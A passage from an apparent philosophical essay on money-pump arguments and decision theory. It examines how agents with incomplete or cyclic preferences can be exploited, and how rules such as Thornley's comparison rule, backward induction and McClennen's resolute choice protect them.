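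A third experiment, at the University of Alicante, used pairs of lotteries instead of headsets. Overall consistency did not differ significantly between people who had to choose and people who could defer, although those who actually deferred were more consistent than the rest.

Deferral in these experiments was also easier than refusing a trade in the dean's office. The students had no headset to keep, and they knew they would get another chance to choose. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, whose work Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, let people leave a choice between two gambles to a randomizing device. Half of their subjects did so more than once. In a follow-up, about half of these subjects would never pay even a small amount for the device, and about a third always would. Cettolin and Riedl took refusal to pay as a sign of incomplete preferences of Bewley's kind, and willingness to pay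 as a sign that some people like to randomize.

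## Never accepting less than what was turned down

An agent that sometimes trades across a preferential gap, on a whim or by tossing a coin, loses the protection of the strict-preference rule. It can recover much of that protection by remembering what it has turned down. Two rules use such a memory:

- The item rule: never take back a thing you have given up.
- The comparison rule: never choose an option you like less than one you turned down earlier.

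Both rules stop the scholar from buying contract A back from the dean, but for different reasons. Once she has given up A, the item rule forbids her from taking it back on any terms, even with a bonus, but allows anything she has never held. The comparison rule allows her to take A back on the original terms or better, but forbids contracts she has never held if she likes them less than something she turned down, either by trading it away or by refusing an offer.

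The item rule can't apply to money, or someone who had once spent $20 could never accept $20 again. It is also a nuisance in ordinary life. A shopper who exchanges a blue coat for a red one and then finds the red one doesn't fit couldn't get the blue one back, even for free.

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, proposed the comparison rule in *There are no coherence theorems* in 2023: "if I previously turned down some option X", then "I will not choose any option that I strictly disprefer to X". Later that year he made it part of the broader Caprice Rule, which treats an agent with preferential gaps as having several utility functions that disagree about some options. The agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that ranks at least as high on all the functions and higher on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. The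 Caprice Rule implies the comparison rule but also covers future trades, so an agent that knows it can trade A for B and then B for A+ is not allowed to settle for A.

### The dean's offers

Suppose the scholar follows one of the two rules and otherwise judges each offer by itself, as before. Each swap costs $20.

| Offer | Item rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| C for A | Accepts | Accepts |
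| B for C | Accepts, since she has never held B | Refuses, since she likes B less than A |
| A for what she now holds | Refuses, since she gave up A | Permits neither option |
| Result | B, $40 paid | C, $20 paid, if she then keeps what she has |

The item rule works only if she recognizes A when it is offered again. The dean could retype the contract, call it D and take his $20 out of the salary. If she identifies items by the name on the contract, she will accept D. If she instead counts every full professorship as the same item, she will refuse D, but she will also have to refuse a full professorship at $7,000. The comparison rule avoids this problem because she only has to notice that $4,980 is less than $5,000 for the same rank.

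The item rule does limit her losses. If there are N distinct things she could hold, she can make at most N − 1 trades before she has held them all, so the dean can collect at most (N − 1) × $20. The limit gives her little protection if he can keep inventing contracts that she counts as new.

In a longer circle, the comparison rule may stop her only slightly earlier than the item rule. With ten contracts, the item rule lets her pay nine times. Under the comparison rule she pays at most eight times, because the ninth offer is for a contract she likes less than the one she started with, so she must refuse it. She would stop sooner if she also preferred her first contract to one offered before that.

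### When the rule permits nothing

Once the scholar has refused B, she has turned down both A and B. Paying another $20 for A would get her a worse version of the A she gave up, and keeping C would leave her with something she likes less than B. The comparison rule permits neither, so she needs a default for such cases.

If her default is to keep what she has, she stays with C, having paid $20 in all for a contract she prefers to her original one even at that price. If her default is to follow her current preference, the dean can offer B again. The rule permits neither B nor C, so she follows her preference and pays $20 for B. Then he offers A, the rule again permits neither option, and she pays another $20. She has now lost $60, and nothing prevents the dean from repeating the cycle. So with cyclic preferences, the default matters at least as much as the rule.

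The gambler with the $1 million and $3 million tickets can also run out of permitted options, even if her preferences aren't circular. Suppose she paid $20 to swap her first ticket for the coin flip, the event has occurred, and she can pay another $20 for a certain $1 million. Her first ticket would have paid $1 million without any fees. The rule permits neither paying, which would leave her with $40 less than that, nor refusing, which would leave her with a coin flip she likes less than $1 million.

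She could instead rate the old ticket by what it was when she gave it up, a two-in-three chance of $1 million. A certain $1 million less $40 is better than that, so the rule would let her pay the second $20 and complete the pump. The comparison rule doesn't solve her problem on either reading, though a default of keeping the coin flip would save her the second payment.

### Trading across a gap

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the comparison rule works without a default. If the agent goes on to the choice between A− and B, it has already turned down A, so it may not take A− and takes B instead. It has no preference between A− and B, so the rule doesn't make it take an option it prefers less.

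The rule also stops an exploiter from repeatedly taking money from an agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a preferential gap. The agent may pay $20 to swap A for B, but the rule forbids it from paying another $20 to swap back, because it would then have A minus $40, which is worse than the A it gave up, so the exploiter can get the $20 only once.

The item rule does less well here, because the last option in the pump doesn't have to be a version of the first. Someone might leave a hospital job for a career in music, and later get an offer from another hospital on slightly worse terms. The item rule would let her take it because it is a different job, but the comparison rule would not.

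Thornley claims that his policy protects an agent from every money pump aimed at preferential gaps, and that it never makes the agent act against a preference. For the second claim, he assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C. It knew what was coming, so it does not prefer A to both of them.
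2. Suppose it does prefer A to B. The rule then forbids B, and the agent has to take C.
3. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C.
4. But then it would prefer A to B and B to C, and so by transitivity A to C. It would prefer A to both options, which contradicts step 1.

Transitivity ensures that the agent never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one, and foresight ensures that at least one option is permitted. An agent without foresight might give up a job for a choice between two others and find both worse than the one it gave up. The scholar in the dean's office lacks transitivity. When the dean offers her B, she must keep C under the rule, although she would pay $20 to swap it for B.

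Under the comparison rule, an agent may choose differently between the same two options depending on how it reached them. Economists often regard such inconsistency as a fault, but *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) argues that choices can form a cycle and still be rational if the preferences behind them are incomplete. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B and between B and A−, and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. It won't swap A− for B or B for A, but it will swap A− for A. An observer who took these choices for preferences would conclude that the agent prefers A− to B, B to A, and A to A−, yet no series of offers can move it from A to A−.

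Mandler (2025) concludes in *The Rationality of Choice* that an agent can violate Completeness or Transitivity without leaving itself worse off, whichever way one defines preferences. Preferences can have gaps if they are judgments about welfare, and can form a cycle if they are what the agent chooses. In both cases, the agent can avoid harm by following the strict-preference rule and keeping what it has until a clear improvement comes along. The comparison rule is looser because it lets an agent switch between options it can't rank, as long as the new option isn't worse than anything it has turned down.

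Behavioural economists usually explain people's bias towards what they already have by supposing that their preferences change with their possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as several agents, so nobody can judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. If her preferences are fixed but incomplete, they still provide a standard for judging her decisions, and we need the same standard to judge whether a patch works.

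### What the agent has to remember

The item rule requires only a list of names, or some other way to recognize each item. The comparison rule requires a description of each option detailed enough to compare it with later ones, including what the agent had paid by then. Every yes-or-no offer adds one entry, either the thing the agent gave up or the offer it refused. A trader who considers 1,000 offers a day would have 365,000 entries after a year. These would take little storage, but without pruning she would have to compare each new offer with all of them.

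If her preferences are transitive, she can shorten the list considerably. Suppose she has turned down both X and Y and prefers Y to X. Anything worse than X is also worse than Y, so she can delete X. If she swaps X for something better, she doesn't need to record X at all, because anything X would have ruled out is also worse than what she now holds. She also doesn't need to record trades between options she is indifferent between. Mandler (2009) showed in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* that such trades never lead to an inferior outcome, while trades across gaps can. The list then contains only options with gaps or indifference between them, and one entry can stand for all equally good options.

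The scholar cannot safely do this. When she swaps A for C, she deletes A because she prefers C. Her list is now empty, so when the dean offers B, she accepts and deletes C. When he then offers A, nothing on her list rules it out, and she pays her third $20. An agent with cyclic preferences has to keep the full list, and an agent that doesn't know whether its preferences are cyclic cannot tell whether pruning is safe.

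The list may also need entries for things the agent never held and nobody directly offered. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Someone can't decide between a safari holiday and a scuba diving holiday, and adding $50 to either would not settle it. The safari tickets are in one box and the scuba tickets are in another. On Monday she puts $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she chooses a box. If she puts the money in the safari box and then chooses the scuba box, she ends up with $50 less than if she had put the money in the scuba box.

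The comparison rule prevents this only if she counts scuba with $50 as something she turned down on Monday. She has to record what each decision ruled out. A sequence of ten yes-or-no choices can have 1,024 outcomes, and the first choice may rule out half of them. If Tuesday's choice is unexpected, she has to work out afterwards what Monday's choice ruled out. Martin Peterson has objected to relying on plans because some choices are unforeseen, though Bradley doubts that one should demand consistency from people who don't know what options they will have. A rule based on memory at least doesn't require her to have made a plan on Monday.

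### When to clear the list

In a decision tree, the agent starts with an empty list of options it has turned down. In practice, it is often unclear when one decision problem ends and the next begins, and an agent that never clears its list may end up bound by offers that no longer matter. Suppose a homeowner refuses $400,000 for her house because she can't say whether she prefers the house or the money. A year later, a motorway opens next door and the best offer is $380,000. She would now much rather have the money. But $380,000 is worse than the $400,000 she turned down, and so is a house beside a motorway. The comparison rule therefore permits neither selling nor keeping the house, even though her preferences aren't circular.

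She is stuck with the house if her default is to keep what she has, but she sells it if her default is to follow her current preference. In the dean's case, the scholar should have defaulted to keeping what she had, because following her preference cost her another $40. An agent could delete old offers when circumstances change for reasons unrelated to its own trades, but it would have to distinguish those changes from ones an exploiter has arranged.

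Clearing the list at regular intervals lets an exploiter take money from the agent again after each clearing. Suppose the agent that tosses a coin between A and B clears its list every month. Each month it can pay $20 for one swap, and the rule then stops it from swapping back until the list is cleared again. A patient exploiter could take up to $240 a year. Clearing the list once a year would reduce this to $20, but old offers would constrain the agent for longer.

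An agent that remembers only what it started with can still be exploited. It would never end up with something worse than its original A, but if it had gaps between A, B and a third option D, an exploiter could move it back and forth between B and D, charging $20 each time. Each new version of B would be worse than the last but still not worse than A. If the gap with A closed only when the agent was $5,000 down, the exploiter could take nearly $5,000.

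### Lost, altered and inherited lists

Forgetting A has the same effect as clearing it from the list. An agent that holds B and doesn't remember giving up A has no reason to refuse A−. An exploiter who can delete entries can therefore run the pump again. He can also do harm by adding entries. If he made the scholar believe that she had once turned down contract A with a $10,000 bonus, the rule would forbid every contract on the dean's desk, because each is worse than that one, and she would have to fall back on her default.

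Copies of an agent that share property also have to share a list of the options they have turned down. Suppose one copy swaps A for B, and the next day the exploiter meets another copy whose list is empty. The second copy may swap B for A−, although neither copy has broken the rule according to its own list. Companies have the same problem when two buyers trade on one account.

A successor with different preferences may be worse off with the list than without it. Suppose the first agent turned down a career in music because it had a gap between music and medicine. Its successor strictly prefers music, but only medical jobs are now available. The successor considers all of them worse than the music career on the list it inherited, so the comparison rule permits none. A successor that discards the list avoids this problem, but an exploiter can then continue from where he stopped with the first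 agent.

### The sunk-cost objection

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because they violate a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether an option is rational at a given choice depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. On this view, the lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost at the second choice in the Single-Souring Money Pump, like money already spent on a bad film, and gives the agent no reason to avoid A−.

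Gustafsson needs this principle for a stronger, forcing pump. Its last choice is between A and B−, and the agent reaches it only by turning down B. If past options don't matter, the agent might take B− there, so it accepts B one step earlier as a precaution. Reasoning backwards, it therefore pays at the first choice for an A it could have kept for free. Under the comparison rule, the agent would not take B− after turning down B, so it can refuse every earlier offer and choose A at the end, and the pump fails.

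Bradley discusses a related objection from Adam Elga. Suppose two people have the same preferences and face the same choice between a safari with $50 and scuba diving without it. One put the money there herself the day before, and the other has just walked in. Under the rule, only the newcomer may choose scuba diving, which seems odd. Hedden holds that what is rational for someone depends only on her present state of mind. An agent following the comparison rule could answer that its list is part of its present state of mind. Hedden's view excludes the list only if preferences are the only part of that state that counts, which defenders of the rule deny.

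The economist Mark Machina had tried to answer the sunk-cost charge in 1989. In his example, which Gustafsson retells, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than pick. Abigail wins the toss. The mother now wants to give her the treat rather than toss again, although before the toss she preferred tossing to just giving it to Abigail. What might have happened still matters to her, and this seems reasonable.

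Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her, so the mother's preference concerns what she can still bring about. He grants that earlier choices can affect what present options are worth, but denies that options the agent passed up can do so. His reply seems right about the mother, and it limits how far her example supports the comparison rule. The scholar cares about rank and pay, and nothing in the story suggests that she would value a contract less because she once had a better one.

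Thornley points out that Omohundro's kind of argument needs a premise about behaviour, namely that what a sufficiently advanced agent is disposed to choose will not depend on parts of the decision tree it can no longer reach. That premise is false if any such agent follows the comparison rule, whether or not rationality requires it to. Thornley does not try to show that Decision-Tree Separability is false as a principle of rationality. He thinks an agent with gaps has good reason to follow the rule, because it prevents exploitation and never requires the agent to act against a preference.

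If he is right, the problem extends to Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity and Independence. They assume Completeness, so they don't apply to an agent that keeps its preferential gaps. Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences doesn't need that assumption.

Honouring sunk costs is usually a mistake because it makes people do things they would now rather not do, such as sitting through the rest of the film. An agent with a gap between A− and B loses nothing by its own preferences when it lets its history decide between them. But at the second offer, the rule makes the scholar keep C when she wants B, because of a contract that is no longer available. This would happen each time the rule protected her, so an agent free to change its rules would have some reason to drop this one.

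## Looking ahead: backward induction

An agent that predicts its own later choices can refuse B at the dean's second offer without acting against any preference, because it knows where accepting would lead.

This is sophisticated choice, and the method behind it is backward induction. The agent starts with the last choice in the decision tree, works out what it would do there, and takes that prediction for granted when it considers the choice before. It continues in this way until it reaches the present. In the standard pump, where only the last swap costs anything, the scholar reasons as follows:

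1. At the third offer, she would hold B and could have A−. She prefers A−, so she would take it.
2. At the second offer, she would hold C. Accepting B leads to A−, and refusing leaves her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse.
3. At the first offer, she holds A. Accepting leaves her with C, and refusing leaves her with A. She prefers C, so she accepts.

She makes one trade and ends with C. If the dean charges $20 for every swap, she pays him once, for a contract she thinks is worth the money. Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that the protection holds for circles of any length. If a refusal ends the offers, an agent that predicts its own choices correctly doesn't need a list of the things it has turned down. It knows where the first trade will lead, and makes that trade only if it prefers the result to what it has.

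### An exploiter who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the money pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he discovered a version that it doesn't stop. The exploiter tells a scholar who holds A that he will make exactly three offers. He offers her C if she holds A, B if she holds C, and A− if she holds B. If she refuses, he repeats the offer at the next stage. Refusing the first offer no longer ensures that she keeps A, because she may accept a later one.

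The scholar again starts from the end:

| Offer | In hand | On offer | Ends with if she accepts | Ends with if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B | A− | A− | B |
| Third | C | B | B | C |
| Third | A | C | C | A |
| Second | C | B | A− | B |
| Second | A | C | B | C |
| First | A | C | A− | B |

In every row, she prefers what she gets by accepting. She therefore makes all three trades and ends with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing three times.

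If she refuses one offer, she only ends up one trade further back in the circle, with something she likes less. Rabinowicz proved that this holds for any number of options and any number of offers, as long as the fees never reverse a preference. If the dean announced 30 offers at $20 each, the scholar would accept them all and pay $600 to end up with the contract she started with.

The economist Ken Binmore and others have raised a standard objection to backward induction in general, and it applies to this reasoning. The scholar has to predict what she would do after refusing the first offer. But if backward induction is the rational way to choose, refusing that offer is irrational, and she would then have reason to doubt that she would choose rationally next time.

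Gustafsson shows how such doubts could block the pump. Suppose the scholar expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would refuse the other two against her own preferences and end with C. If she refuses the first offer, she expects to accept the other two and end with B. She prefers B to C, so she refuses. Accepting would now be irrational, and she predicts blunders only if she accepts, so her forecast is consistent with the assumption that she stays rational as long as she has always been rational. She ends with B, which she likes less than A, but the exploiter gets no money.

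Rabinowicz answers that an agent with firm confidence in its own reasoning could dismiss one or two slips as isolated mistakes. Dougherty replies that some agents are less confident, and that two slips in a row would be quite a coincidence. He also says Rabinowicz overlooks a choice that follows an irrational one, but the passage he quotes is about the standard pump, where Rabinowicz is right. Dougherty's main point still holds, but its importance depends on what the agent knows about itself. A system that could inspect its own design, as Omohundro imagined, would have better evidence about its later choices than its past slips provide.

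### Paying at the start

The objection doesn't apply to a tree in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Rabinowicz calls such a tree BI-terminating, and the recommended choices in it can be defended without assuming anything about how the agent behaves after a mistake. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes one. In the dean's office example, the scholar can swap A for B, then B for C, and then C for A with a $20 bonus, and the first refusal ends the offers. At the last offer she would keep C, because the $20 doesn't make up for the lower salary. Knowing this, she would keep B at the second offer, and so she keeps A at the first. She misses a free $20 but loses nothing she started with.

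Rabinowicz thought at the time that actual exploitation would require a tree that was not BI-terminating. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that it doesn't. In their Upfront Money Pump, the scholar starts with A and the offers end as soon as she accepts one:

1. The dean offers A−, which means that she gives him $20 and keeps her contract.
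2. If she refuses, he offers B for A.
3. If she refuses again, he offers C for A. If she refuses that too, she keeps A.

At the third offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between A− and B, and she pays the dean $20 and gets nothing in return except an end to his offers.

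The argument assumes only that the scholar stays rational, and trusts herself to do so, as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose refusing to pay is rational. She then reaches the second offer with her trust intact. If refusing B were also rational, she would take C at the third offer, and she would know this at the second. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational, and she would take B. Refusing to pay would then get her B, which she likes less than A−, so refusing to pay isn't rational either.

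Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a longer version, the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, and the one before that is A for three cents. Each earlier offer costs one cent more, up to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. The scholar always prefers the contract on offer to the next one by more than the one-cent difference in price, so she would rather accept than wait. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays more than $1 million for a contract she already has. The tree contains about 100 million offers, but the exploiter makes only the first.

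The result requires her preferences to stay cyclic however much she has to pay. This is unlikely for someone on $5,000 a year, who would presumably stop caring about the rank of her professorship well before she went bankrupt. If her preferences stopped being cyclic once a contract cost more than $600, the exploiter could take only about $600 this way.

One might defend the scholar's payment as the best she can do, since she can't secure A for free when she knows she would accept B at the next offer. Gustafsson grants that paying seems rational given the scholar's preferences, but blames the preferences. In 2000, Rabinowicz more cautiously held that a person can have good grounds for cyclic preferences, since options differ in many respects, and that being exploitable doesn't by itself make those preferences irrational. For Omohundro's forecast, the loss matters whether or not the preferences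 are irrational. Foresight doesn't prevent the loss, and an agent with enough foresight to pay the dean can also see that it is paying because of its preferences.

### Which pump works against which rule

A myopic scholar pays in the standard pump but loses nothing in the Upfront pump. There she compares A− with A and refuses, compares B with A and refuses again, then compares C with A and accepts. She gets a contract she prefers to her own without paying for it, while a scholar who looks ahead is $20 poorer.

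The table shows what the scholar ends with under four rules. She loses money only when she ends with A−.

| Rule | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | A− | A− | C |
| Backward induction | C | A− | A− |
| Refuse every trade | A | A | A |
| Comparison rule | C | C | A |

The last row assumes that she otherwise judges each offer by itself and keeps what she has when the comparison rule permits nothing. In the Upfront pump, the rule forbids her to take C because she has just turned down B, which she prefers. With repeated offers, she stops at C, as she does in the standard pump.

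An exploiter therefore has to know the agent's choice rule as well as its preferences. If he tries the Upfront pump on a myopic scholar, he gives her C for A and makes no money. Needing to know the rule lowers the chance that a given encounter leads to a loss, and gives the agent a reason to keep its rule private. The protection is limited, because an exploiter who can't tell whether the scholar looks ahead could use repeated offers, which work in both cases. He would then rely on her to trust her own judgment after a mistake.

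### Agents that dislike unknown odds

Foresight can also fail to protect agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider people who care whether they know the odds. For example, someone might rather bet on a fair coin than on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of red and black balls, whichever colour the bet is on. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961. Many economists consider it reasonable, though it doesn't fit expected utility theory.

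Suppose there are four tickets, for heads, tails, red and black, and each pays $100 if it wins. The agent prefers the heads ticket to the red one and the tails ticket to the black one. She is about to learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning that the result is either heads and red or tails and black.

- If they match, the heads ticket and the red ticket win in exactly the same cases, so she no longer prefers heads to red.
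- If they don't match, the red ticket wins exactly when the tails ticket does. So if she then likes tails at least as much as heads, she also likes red at least as much as heads.

Whatever she learns, her preference for heads over red will disappear, unless she would prefer heads to tails after learning that the results don't match. If she would, her preference for tails over black will disappear instead, because the black ticket wins exactly when the heads ticket does if the results don't match.

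An exploiter can use this change. Suppose she holds a heads ticket that pays $1 less than the full amount, and she would still prefer it to the red ticket if the shortfall were $2. He lets her choose between giving up another $1 to keep her ticket and hearing whether the results match, after which he will offer to swap her ticket for the red one. She knows she would accept the swap after either answer, because she would no longer prefer heads and her ticket is $1 short. For now she prefers the heads ticket to the red one even with a $2 shortfall, so she gives up the dollar. She could have kept the dollar by listening to the answer and refusing the swap.

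This tree is BI-terminating too, so the argument doesn't depend on what she would do after an irrational choice. Earlier results against ambiguity-averse agents required a stronger form of backward induction, agents who choose naively, or more assumptions about their preferences. Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences stay complete and transitive as she learns things, that she ignores possibilities she has ruled out, and that a small enough penalty never reverses a preference. Their argument therefore doesn't cover people with preferential gaps of Bewley's kind or someone who uses known odds only to break exact ties.

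Myopic and naive agents again require a different tree. Such an agent starts with a red ticket that pays slightly more than usual. She swaps it for the heads ticket, learns whether the results match, and then swaps the heads ticket for an ordinary red ticket.

### Refusing free information

Elga and Gustafsson's agent pays to avoid learning something that she would then act on. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates Independence will sometimes refuse free information.

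The gambler with the $1 million and $3 million tickets, for example, gets nothing unless an event with probability two-thirds occurs. If it does, she receives either $1 million or a coin flip for $3 million, whichever she has chosen. She may choose now, or wait to learn, free of charge, whether the event has occurred.

| | Her choice | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
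| Choose now | Coin flip | 1/3 | $3 million | $1 million |
| Find out first | $1 million for certain | 2/3 | $1 million | About $667,000 |

If she finds out that the event has occurred, she will take the certain $1 million, as before. At the start, finding out first therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so she refuses the information. She was earlier willing to pay $20 to swap the $1 million gamble for the $3 million one, so she would also pay $20 not to be told.

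Wakker's argument works for any violation of Independence, as long as the agent can compare all prospects and has transitive preferences. An expected-utility maximizer never has a reason to decline free information. Wakker assumes that the information changes only what the agent knows. People also avoid information because they fear bad news or don't want the responsibility, and Wakker would include such motives when describing the outcomes. He admits that this may make his argument look circular, since one can explain away any counterexample by saying that the information had some side effect.

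*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives an urn example in which the refusal has a dollar price. The urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent wins $10 if the ball drawn is yellow. She also bets on either black or red, and wins $10 if that colour comes up. She values every dollar equally, and judges each bet by the least favourable mix of balls consistent with what she knows.

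If she bets before she learns anything, she chooses red. Red and yellow together make up 80 of the 120 balls, so the bet is worth $6.67. Black and yellow together might make up only 40 balls, so betting on black is worth $3.33.

If she first learns that the ball isn't yellow, she changes her mind and bets on black. There may be no red balls, so a bet on red could be worthless, while the chance of black is now at least one in three. If she looks ahead, she knows she would do this, so she values finding out first at only $3.33 and would pay up to $3.33 not to find out.

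Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she should be embarrassed, like a statistician who chooses not to look at all the data. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, replies that she doesn't object to the information itself. If she could commit to betting on red, the bet would be worth $6.67 to her whether or not she heard the news first. In his view, she is weighing the value of information against the value of commitment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that commitment makes sense when it influences an opponent or guards against a craving such as the desire to smoke, and that she has neither reason.

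Siniscalchi seems right about where the loss comes from, but his explanation doesn't reduce it. Unless the agent can commit herself, she has to give up either money or information. The loss may be larger if she could have used the same information in other decisions.

### Knowing and computing the tree

Backward induction also requires the agent to know what offers are coming. The dean could mislead the scholar by letting her believe that a refusal would end his offers. She would pay $20 for C and refuse B, as in the standard pump. If he then offered B again for another $20, and truthfully said it was his last offer, she would accept. She would have paid $40 for a contract she likes less than the one she started with.

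The dean can also use a false threat in the Upfront pump. The scholar pays because of what she expects him to offer later, so he doesn't need to have contracts B and C as long as she believes that he does. A myopic scholar would ignore the threat. If the dean never says how many offers he will make, a scholar who uses backward induction may have no last offer to start from.

The amount of computation depends on how much of the history matters. If each of 30 yes-or-no offers leads to another, whatever the answer, the full tree has more than a billion choice points. In the pump with repeated offers, what the scholar holds and what she has paid depend only on how many trades she has made. At each offer, she can treat all paths with the same number of trades as one, which leaves 465 situations to consider. An agent that also follows the comparison rule can't always combine paths, because it may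 have turned down different options on two paths to the same contract.

Finally, an agent that looks ahead may have to pay to restrict its own later choices. If a notary offered to void anything the scholar signed for the rest of the day, she would pay him $5 rather than give the dean $20. The gambler would pay someone to hold her to the coin flip so that she could safely hear the news. Both could avoid these fees if they could make a plan and keep to it even when they later preferred something else.

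## Choosing a plan and keeping to it

An agent that can hold itself to a decision does not need to pay a notary. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent picks a whole plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else. In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean offers the scholar A−, then B, then C, and stops as soon as she accepts something. A resolute scholar can plan to refuse all three offers and so keep contract A and her $20.

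### Picking the plan

Cyclic preferences make it hard to settle on a plan, because each outcome the scholar could aim for loses to another. The Uncovered-Choice Rule still leaves her something to aim for, since it excludes an outcome only when some other outcome beats both it and everything it beats.

| Outcome | Beats | Loses to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | Stays, because C does not beat B |
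| A− | B | A, C | Drops out, because A also beats B |
| B | C | A, A− | Stays, because neither A nor A− beats C |
| C | A, A− | B | Stays, because B beats neither A nor A− |

She may therefore plan to end with any of the three contracts, as long as she doesn't pay for A. This protection depends on her choice rule. Gustafsson mentions an alternative from Thomas Schwartz, which permits every outcome in a smallest group where no outcome outside the group beats any inside it. Because she prefers A− to B, B to C, C to A, and A to A−, all four outcomes form one circle. Schwartz's rule would then permit A− too, so she could resolutely plan to give the dean $20 for nothing.

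The scholar would also have no acceptable plan to be resolute about if her cycle were vicious. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if the agent can't regard any of its options as worth choosing from the whole set, and benign if she can. McClennen assumes that something is always worth choosing, so for him every cycle is benign.

Suppose it is benign. Each of her three possible plans for the Upfront pump requires her to act against a preference exactly once:

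| Planned result | What she does | Where she needs resolve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses everything | At the third offer, where she prefers C to A |
| B | Refuses A−, accepts B | At the first offer, where she prefers A− to B |
| C | Refuses A− and B, accepts C | At the second offer, where she prefers B to C |

The dean makes no money from any of them. But resolute choice doesn't guarantee her a good result. If the dean charges $20 for every swap, as in the original story, the Uncovered-Choice Rule lets her plan to swap twice and stop at B. She would then pay him $40 for a contract she likes less than the one she started with. This is not a money pump, because B was never available for free. Rabinowicz uses a plan of this kind to illustrate resolute choice.

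### What holds her to it

Gustafsson distinguishes several accounts of what happens when the scholar reaches the offer where she needs resolve to keep to her plan. The accounts disagree about whether her preferences stay the same at that point, and therefore about whether resolute choice is a patch at all.

On the simplest account, she still prefers C to A at the third offer and refuses C anyway. Her preferences haven't changed, so this is a patch. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against what one prefers, all things considered, at the moment of choice. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended such choices on the grounds that following the plan leaves her better off, since she keeps A when she would otherwise have paid for A−, which is worse. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the third offer A− is no longer an option and she is choosing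 between A and C.

McClennen's answer, as Rabinowicz explains it, is that adopting a plan changes what the agent prefers. Once the scholar has committed herself to A, she no longer prefers C when the dean offers it. This removes one of the three rankings that made her preferences cyclic. She now prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, which fits a utility function. This is self-repair, at least while the plan lasts. If she went back to preferring C to A after leaving the office, she would have to repair her preferences again before the next meeting.

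Gustafsson thinks this account concedes his case. If she has to change her preferences to escape, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He also argues that changing her preferences is an extra option and belongs in the decision tree as a separate branch. An exploiter could attach a cost to that branch. If the cost were high enough, she would reject the branch and face the original pump again.

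Rabinowicz had considered a similar objection to resolute choice in general and rejected it. He argued that a resolute agent can still depart from the plan at every offer. She therefore makes the same series of choices as before, rather than one decision that settles everything, and the tree needs no new branch. This seems right for an agent that refuses C by an effort of will, but it is less convincing for one that has arranged not to want C.

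The philosopher Adrian Piper goes further in linking resolve to consistent preferences. Her chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* treats acting resolutely as acting on "genuine preferences", which involves keeping them transitive. But she denies that having transitive preferences is the same as maximizing utility in any substantial sense. On her view, a scholar who became resolute would remove the cycle from her preferences without necessarily becoming the utility maximizer that Omohundro predicted.

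On another account, the scholar also cares about keeping to her plan. At the third offer, she prefers "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it", although she would choose C over A if she had made no plan. Gustafsson asks why she should care about that. He argues that having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it, and that the reasons for her decision no longer apply. He has the same objection to an overriding wish not to be money-pumped. If she knows at the start that she will take B after refusing A−, she has effectively already lost the chance to keep A for free, and there is no point in making a sacrifice over it.

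Such a preference would protect her, whether or not it is sensible. It is a patch only in a loose sense, because if she acquires it for protection, she has changed her preferences, even though she keeps all three rankings of the contracts.

Another suggestion is that planning makes it impossible for her to deviate. Gustafsson finds this implausible as a description of ordinary planning, since people can still change their minds after making a plan. If she has some special means of removing her later options, using it is also an extra branch in the tree.

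The mildest version has the agent follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help the scholar, who strictly prefers C to A at the third offer. It does help an agent with a preferential gap. Such an agent can plan to trade A for B and then refuse A− when it is offered, because it has no preference between A− and B. Gustafsson claims only that accepting A− wouldn't be irrational, which is enough for his argument but leaves the agent free to adopt the rule. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a formal rule for agents with preferential gaps.

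### Whether later selves should cooperate

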